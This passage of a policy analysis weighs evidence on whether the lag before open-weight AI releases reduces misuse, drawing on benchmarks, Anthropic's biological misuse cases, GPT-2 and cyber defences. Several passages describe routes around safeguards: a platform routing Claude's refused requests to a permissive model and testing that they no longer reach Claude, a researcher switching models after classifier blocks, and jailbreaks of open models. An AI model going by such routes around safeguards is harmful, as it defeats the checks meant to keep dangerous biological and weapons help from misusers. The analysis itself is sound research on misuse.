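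Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 models with almost 2,500 single requests based on real terrorist uses. It judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. When a request was described as research, models complied 42% of the time, up from 17%. Open weights alone did not predict whether a model would comply. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were both among the safest, but two uncensored variants complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

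The benchmark measures whether a model will help, which is the biggest difference between an uncensored variant and a closed model. It can't show how many people have asked such a variant for help. To count them, police would need to record which AI models are on the devices they seize, as in cybercrime cases.

### Anthropic's biological cases

The third indicator concerns people with scientific skills. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published evidence of this kind about its own platform. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and it is seldom clear from a request which one it will lead to.

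The case most relevant to open models began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed risky research on a virus at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Because Claude refused some of their requests, the platform's developers had added a fallback that sent those requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to other models, and wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request still reached Claude.

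The safeguards therefore led the scientists to use a different model for the blocked work, but may not have stopped it. Anthropic does not name the competing model, so it is unclear whether the work depended on open weights.

In another case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. This is some evidence that a provider can limit what a determined user gets from a closed model. The limit would matter less once a downloadable model was better than those two.

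The other three cases involved a reseller's customer, who used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application about a family of viruses in about an hour, and two researchers, who used Claude in work on toxins. The classifiers let most of this through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons. An uncensored open-weight model would have been little more willing than Claude to help with these requests.

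Five selected cases aren't enough to estimate a rate. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in countries it regards as adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it repeated that review every few months with the same methods, the results could be compared over time, although they would miss users who had moved to other models. Anthropic says the five cases are not evidence that Claude has made a biological threat imminent. It also uses them to argue that only verified users should have access to the strongest biological abilities. Closed providers can adopt that policy, but nobody can enforce it on downloaded weights.

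The cases limit how much reassurance the laboratory trial can offer. Hong and colleagues studied novices, whose main difficulty was practical work. Scientists in an established laboratory already have practical skills, equipment and, in some cases, the organisms, so they could benefit from a model that only plans experiments and analyses data. Such people are few, and most have no wish to hurt anyone, but the FBI concluded that one of them sent the 2001 letters.

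Even with a closed model, Anthropic's view was incomplete. The platform sent its customers' requests through a service that kept no data, and Anthropic learned much of what it knows from the developers, who used ordinary accounts to write their code.

No provider would see even that much of how people use private copies of open models, so one would expect no similar reports even if such use were common. Tests can show that the models will comply with harmful requests. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard needed a week to get an open-weight Kimi model to produce material about terrorism and biological weapons. But this was a test rather than real misuse, and the article does not say whether an expert checked the answers. Real misuse would be easier to detect when the attacker tries to obtain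 materials, because a supplier can notice a suspicious order whichever model the buyer used. In 2024, NTIA proposed the availability of materials as an indicator. Records of refused or suspicious orders would be a useful addition, because they would cover users of both open and closed models and would accumulate much faster than attacks.

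## What a missing rise in harm does and does not support

Sexual abuse imagery increased visibly after developers released open image models. For open language models, no published series shows a rise in harm that researchers can attribute to a release, although attackers have used both open and closed models in real campaigns. People who doubt the value of the open-weight lag can draw three conclusions from this mixed record:

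1. Nothing to prevent: little harm followed the open release, so the window had little to prevent.
2. Nobody held back: attackers did their harm through closed models first, so the window held nobody back.
3. Too late: harm followed the open release quickly, so the window was too short or went unused.

All three count against the time-window argument, so it is tempting to use them together, but they need different evidence.

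### The record each inference needs

Let H₀ be the number of incidents a month before any model has a capability, H₁ the number during the lag, and H₂ the number after the open release. These invented records show what each inference requires:

| H₀ | H₁ | H₂ | What the record could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 21 | Nothing to prevent |
| 20 | 60 | 61 | Nobody held back |
| 20 | 22 | 60 | Too late |
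| 20 | 40 | 60 | None of the three in full |

"Nothing to prevent" requires H₂ to stay near H₁, while "too late" requires it to rise well above H₁, so no single record of one kind of harm can support both. Taken strictly, "nobody held back" also conflicts with "too late", because if closed access kept nobody out, publishing the weights would let in no new attackers. In the last row, closed access stopped some attackers and missed others, so the window had some value.

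Attacks through closed models during the lag show only that some people, such as the OALABS attacker, got past the safeguards. Nobody knows how many others gave up after a refusal or a ban. A better test is whether attacks increase sharply after the weights are released. If they do, closed access had been holding people back.

A defence can come too late for two reasons, and each has a different remedy. If it couldn't have been finished in time even with an immediate start, people need earlier warnings or a longer lag between closed models and comparable open ones. If there was enough time but nobody acted, a longer lag might also be wasted. The gap between OpenAI's announcement of DALL-E 2 and the release of Stable Diffusion was about four months, too short for most legislation but perhaps long enough for a website to change its rules.

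A critic can still apply a different inference to each capability, for example "nothing to prevent" to Llama 3.1 405B, "nobody held back" to ordinary hacking and "too late" to abuse imagery. The combined argument is consistent, but it fails if closed providers mostly kept some dangerous capability from attackers and defenders prepared for it in time. Recorded misuse of that capability would also stay flat after the open release, so it would look like a case with nothing to prevent.

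### Telling the explanations apart

A flat record supports "nothing to prevent" only if the model added little danger. It could also be flat because defences worked, attackers were slow to adopt the model or investigators missed the harm. Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Little danger | Attackers with the model do no better than others, even against unprotected targets |
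| Defences worked | Attempts rise, but mostly fail against targets with the new defences |
| Slow adoption | Few seized computers contain the model, the share is growing, and the early users succeed |
| Unseen harm | Thorough checks of randomly chosen organisations find many unreported cases |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the evidence favours the explanation that the model posed little danger, since it never broke into the target machine in Meta's tests. That explanation is less convincing for GLM-5.2, which got about as far on AISI's simulated network as a closed model from the time of Opus 4.5, which was the main model used in the OALABS attacks. Slow adoption and late reporting are more likely explanations for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's high running cost is a further reason to expect slow adoption of that model.

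To see whether defences worked, researchers need to count attempts as well as successes. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month before a release and 10% succeed, which gives 100 break-ins. After the release they make 2,000 attempts a month. 750 are against unprotected organisations, where 10% still succeed, and 1,250 are against organisations with a new defence, where 2% succeed. That gives 75 + 25 break-ins, the same monthly total as before. Without the defence there would have been 200, so the defence prevented half of them.

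Organisations that adopt a defence early may also be more careful in other ways, which would make the defence look more effective than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the same organisations before and after they adopt it, or by asking a supplier to introduce it to organisations in a random order.

Unseen harm is harder to measure with open-weight models because their developers have no usage logs to check. But two security firms could estimate how many cases they both missed by comparing their lists, a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one firm finds 20 campaigns, the other finds 15, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/3, or 100, of which the firms found only 32. If 12 campaigns appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 25, of which the firms found 23.

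The method assumes that either firm could have found any of the campaigns, and that one firm finding a campaign does not help the other find it. If some campaigns are hard for both firms to detect, the estimate will be too low. The method is still a better check on unseen harm than counting press reports, provided competing firms are willing to share enough detail to match their cases.

### Defences built during a lag

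Project Glasswing is the best candidate for a defence that used the lag well. Through it, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the programme launched in April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. One flaw the model found had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

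The start of this window is unusually clear. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in Firefox, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. About four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build working exploits.

A count of flaws found does not show how much harm Glasswing prevented. For a fix to have prevented an attack, four things have to be true:

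1. Attackers did not already know about the flaw.
2. Users installed the fix before an open-weight model could exploit the flaw.
3. The open-weight model could have found and exploited the flaw in the old version.
4. Somebody would have used it against a real target.

Researchers could test the third condition directly by having GLM-5.3 attack the April and August versions of the same programs, with the same computing budget for each version. If it built many more working attacks on the April versions, the fixes had removed opportunities that the open release would otherwise have created. The test would be affordable, since Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each in computing. The fourth condition is harder to test, but attacks on machines whose owners never installed the fixes would be good evidence.

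In the session that Unit 42 recovered, one server's settings and other systems' access controls stopped an agent running on DeepSeek, an open-weight model. These were ordinary precautions, and the account gives no indication that the owners took them in response to what a closed model could already do. The case therefore supports the general claim that defences work against AI-driven attacks, but not the claim that the lag between closed and open-weight models gave people time to build them.

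### GPT-2 and the argument from false alarms

Another sceptical argument is that developers called earlier models dangerous and nothing happened, so there is little reason to believe them now. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

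OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. This is close to the time-window argument, except that OpenAI set the delay itself.

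Reactions to GPT-2's staged release were split from the beginning. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity and a threat to scientific openness. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if they didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous.

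OpenAI spent the following months looking for misuse. As it explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They divided potential attackers into three groups:

| Group | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| People with little skill or money | Some talk of misuse, with little technical understanding |
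| Programmers able to build tools such as spambots | No sign of code for misuse |
| State-backed and other advanced groups | Too difficult for OpenAI to monitor |

Talk of misuse had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted it. A few people had stated explicit plans, but they seemed to lack the means to carry them out. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

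That sentence is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI wrote it on the day it released the full model. It therefore describes nine months in which the public had only the smaller versions. Withholding the full model did not keep the capability from everyone else. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

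Little misuse of GPT-2 was recorded, most likely because the model was not very useful to criminals. It often took several tries to produce a good passage, and OpenAI judged that generating convincing messages without much human supervision was still difficult. But the model did pose some danger, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of it that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

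Defences probably explain little of the missing rise in harm. After nine months, OpenAI had a detector that recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but it acknowledged that this was still not accurate enough for the detector to work alone. If 1% of a million messages came from GPT-2 and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 9,500 machine-written messages and 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct.

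The forecast looks more accurate as a prediction about later models. In November 2019 OpenAI wrote that text generators would be more likely to be misused as they became more reliable and coherent. By April 2025, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam in the Columbia and Barracuda sample, and the Russian network CopyCop had used them to fill fake news sites. OpenAI had identified the right kinds of misuse several years early. This evidence can't show whether language models made spam or disinformation more harmful.

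In 2026 critics added Mythos Preview to the list of false alarms. One of them, Gary Marcus, describes a repeated pattern of "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He points out that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement later worked at Anthropic, and that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called Mythos too dangerous to release. Two months later Anthropic added guardrails and put the model on sale, and there had been no catastrophe.

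Anthropic's commercial incentive is a good reason not to rely on its word alone. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that cybersecurity experts took the model's capabilities seriously, though some doubted the most alarming claims. AISI's independent tests also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks. The later release can't show that the original caution was unnecessary, because Anthropic kept the weights and sold access with safeguards. No one knows what would have happened if anyone could have downloaded Mythos in April.

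### A threshold that is always ahead

Defenders of the time-window argument respond to the point about false alarms by saying that models may become dangerous only above some level of capability. If so, a safe record below that level is weak evidence about models above it. Critics reply that nobody can refute a threshold that is always set just above the latest model's capabilities.

A simple calculation shows what is right in both positions. Suppose someone divides future capability into ten levels. They think there is a 50% chance that no level is dangerous, and a 5% chance for each level that serious harm begins there. Open models then reach the first four levels without causing harm. If harm would have been visible, this rules out four possibilities with a combined probability of 20%, leaving 80%:

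- The chance that no level is dangerous rises from 50% to 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%.
- The chance that harm begins at the fifth level rises from 5% to 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%.

Each safe release should make this person more confident that open models will never be dangerous. It should also make them worry slightly more about the next release than they did at the start, because the threshold can no longer be at a level already passed. If all ten levels turned out to be safe, they would have to give up the idea of a threshold. If they instead said the threshold could be somewhere in levels 11 to 20, the critics' complaint would be justified.

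For rare disasters, even the rise to 62.5% is too large, because models could be dangerously capable for years without an attack. Tests of what a model can do are more informative about these risks than the record of harm.

A warning can be refuted only if its author names a capability, a date and an amount of harm in advance. For hacking, Opus 4.5 is a suitable capability level, because attackers have used it successfully and the open model GLM-5.2 has roughly matched it on one test. Researchers reported three multi-victim operations that used Claude in the seven months after Opus 4.5's release. If attackers used open models of this level just as often from June 2026, and reports took three months to appear, there should be about 6.4 such reports by December 2027 (15 months × 3/7 per month). The chance of seeing one or none would be about 1%. Operation Snowball may already count as one.

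The forecast also has to specify how well investigators can detect campaigns. If they detected only half as many of the campaigns that used open models, the expected number would fall to 3.2, and the chance of finding no more than one would rise to 17%. Someone who made the forecast could then blame poor detection for a low count, unless they had agreed beforehand on how to measure detection.

Critics can likewise avoid being proved wrong by saying, after any attack with an open model, that a closed model would have done the same job. They should therefore state in advance what evidence would convince them that an attacker needed the weights, such as logs in which closed models refuse a request and an uncensored variant of the open model then completes it.

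### What the two sides wrote in July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 turned these disagreements into a public dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release prompted technology companies to write an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter, dated 24 July, and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

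The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They don't claim that the lack of recorded harm proves open models are safe. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that closed models can fail or be obtained by malicious users, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation, which supports the point about defenders.

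The letter favours testing models and tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard can work for common crimes, because evidence accumulates and defenders can respond. It is much less suitable for an engineered epidemic, because the first one could kill many thousands of people. Even for common harms, protections added after a model's release can't remove copies already in circulation, as the history of abuse imagery shows.

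Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in an Anthropic post. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on another model's output.

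Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a half-year lag would be far too short to develop that defence. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models gives limited support for this concern, but it did not test newer models or trained scientists.

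Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed even though they also depend on closed models, so what a company sells doesn't fully explain its position.

Both texts oppose a ban and support testing, but they differ on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much evidence should be required before protections are introduced. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions before a model is released, rather than waiting for victims. But a test can't measure how many people will misuse a model, so records of actual harm would still be needed.

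In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. They did not conclude that the risk was low in all of them, and they stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Their finding is a reason to collect better evidence, and it does not support the claim that a model like GLM-5.2, released more than two years later, must be safe.

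Some open-weight developers accept that they need a wider margin of safety. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an open-weight developer respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than a closed provider would, because it can't monitor or withdraw the model after release. That level would depend on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will deploy it and how resilient society is. Under this approach, evidence that hospitals, software companies and others had used the lag to strengthen their defences could justify releasing a more capable model.
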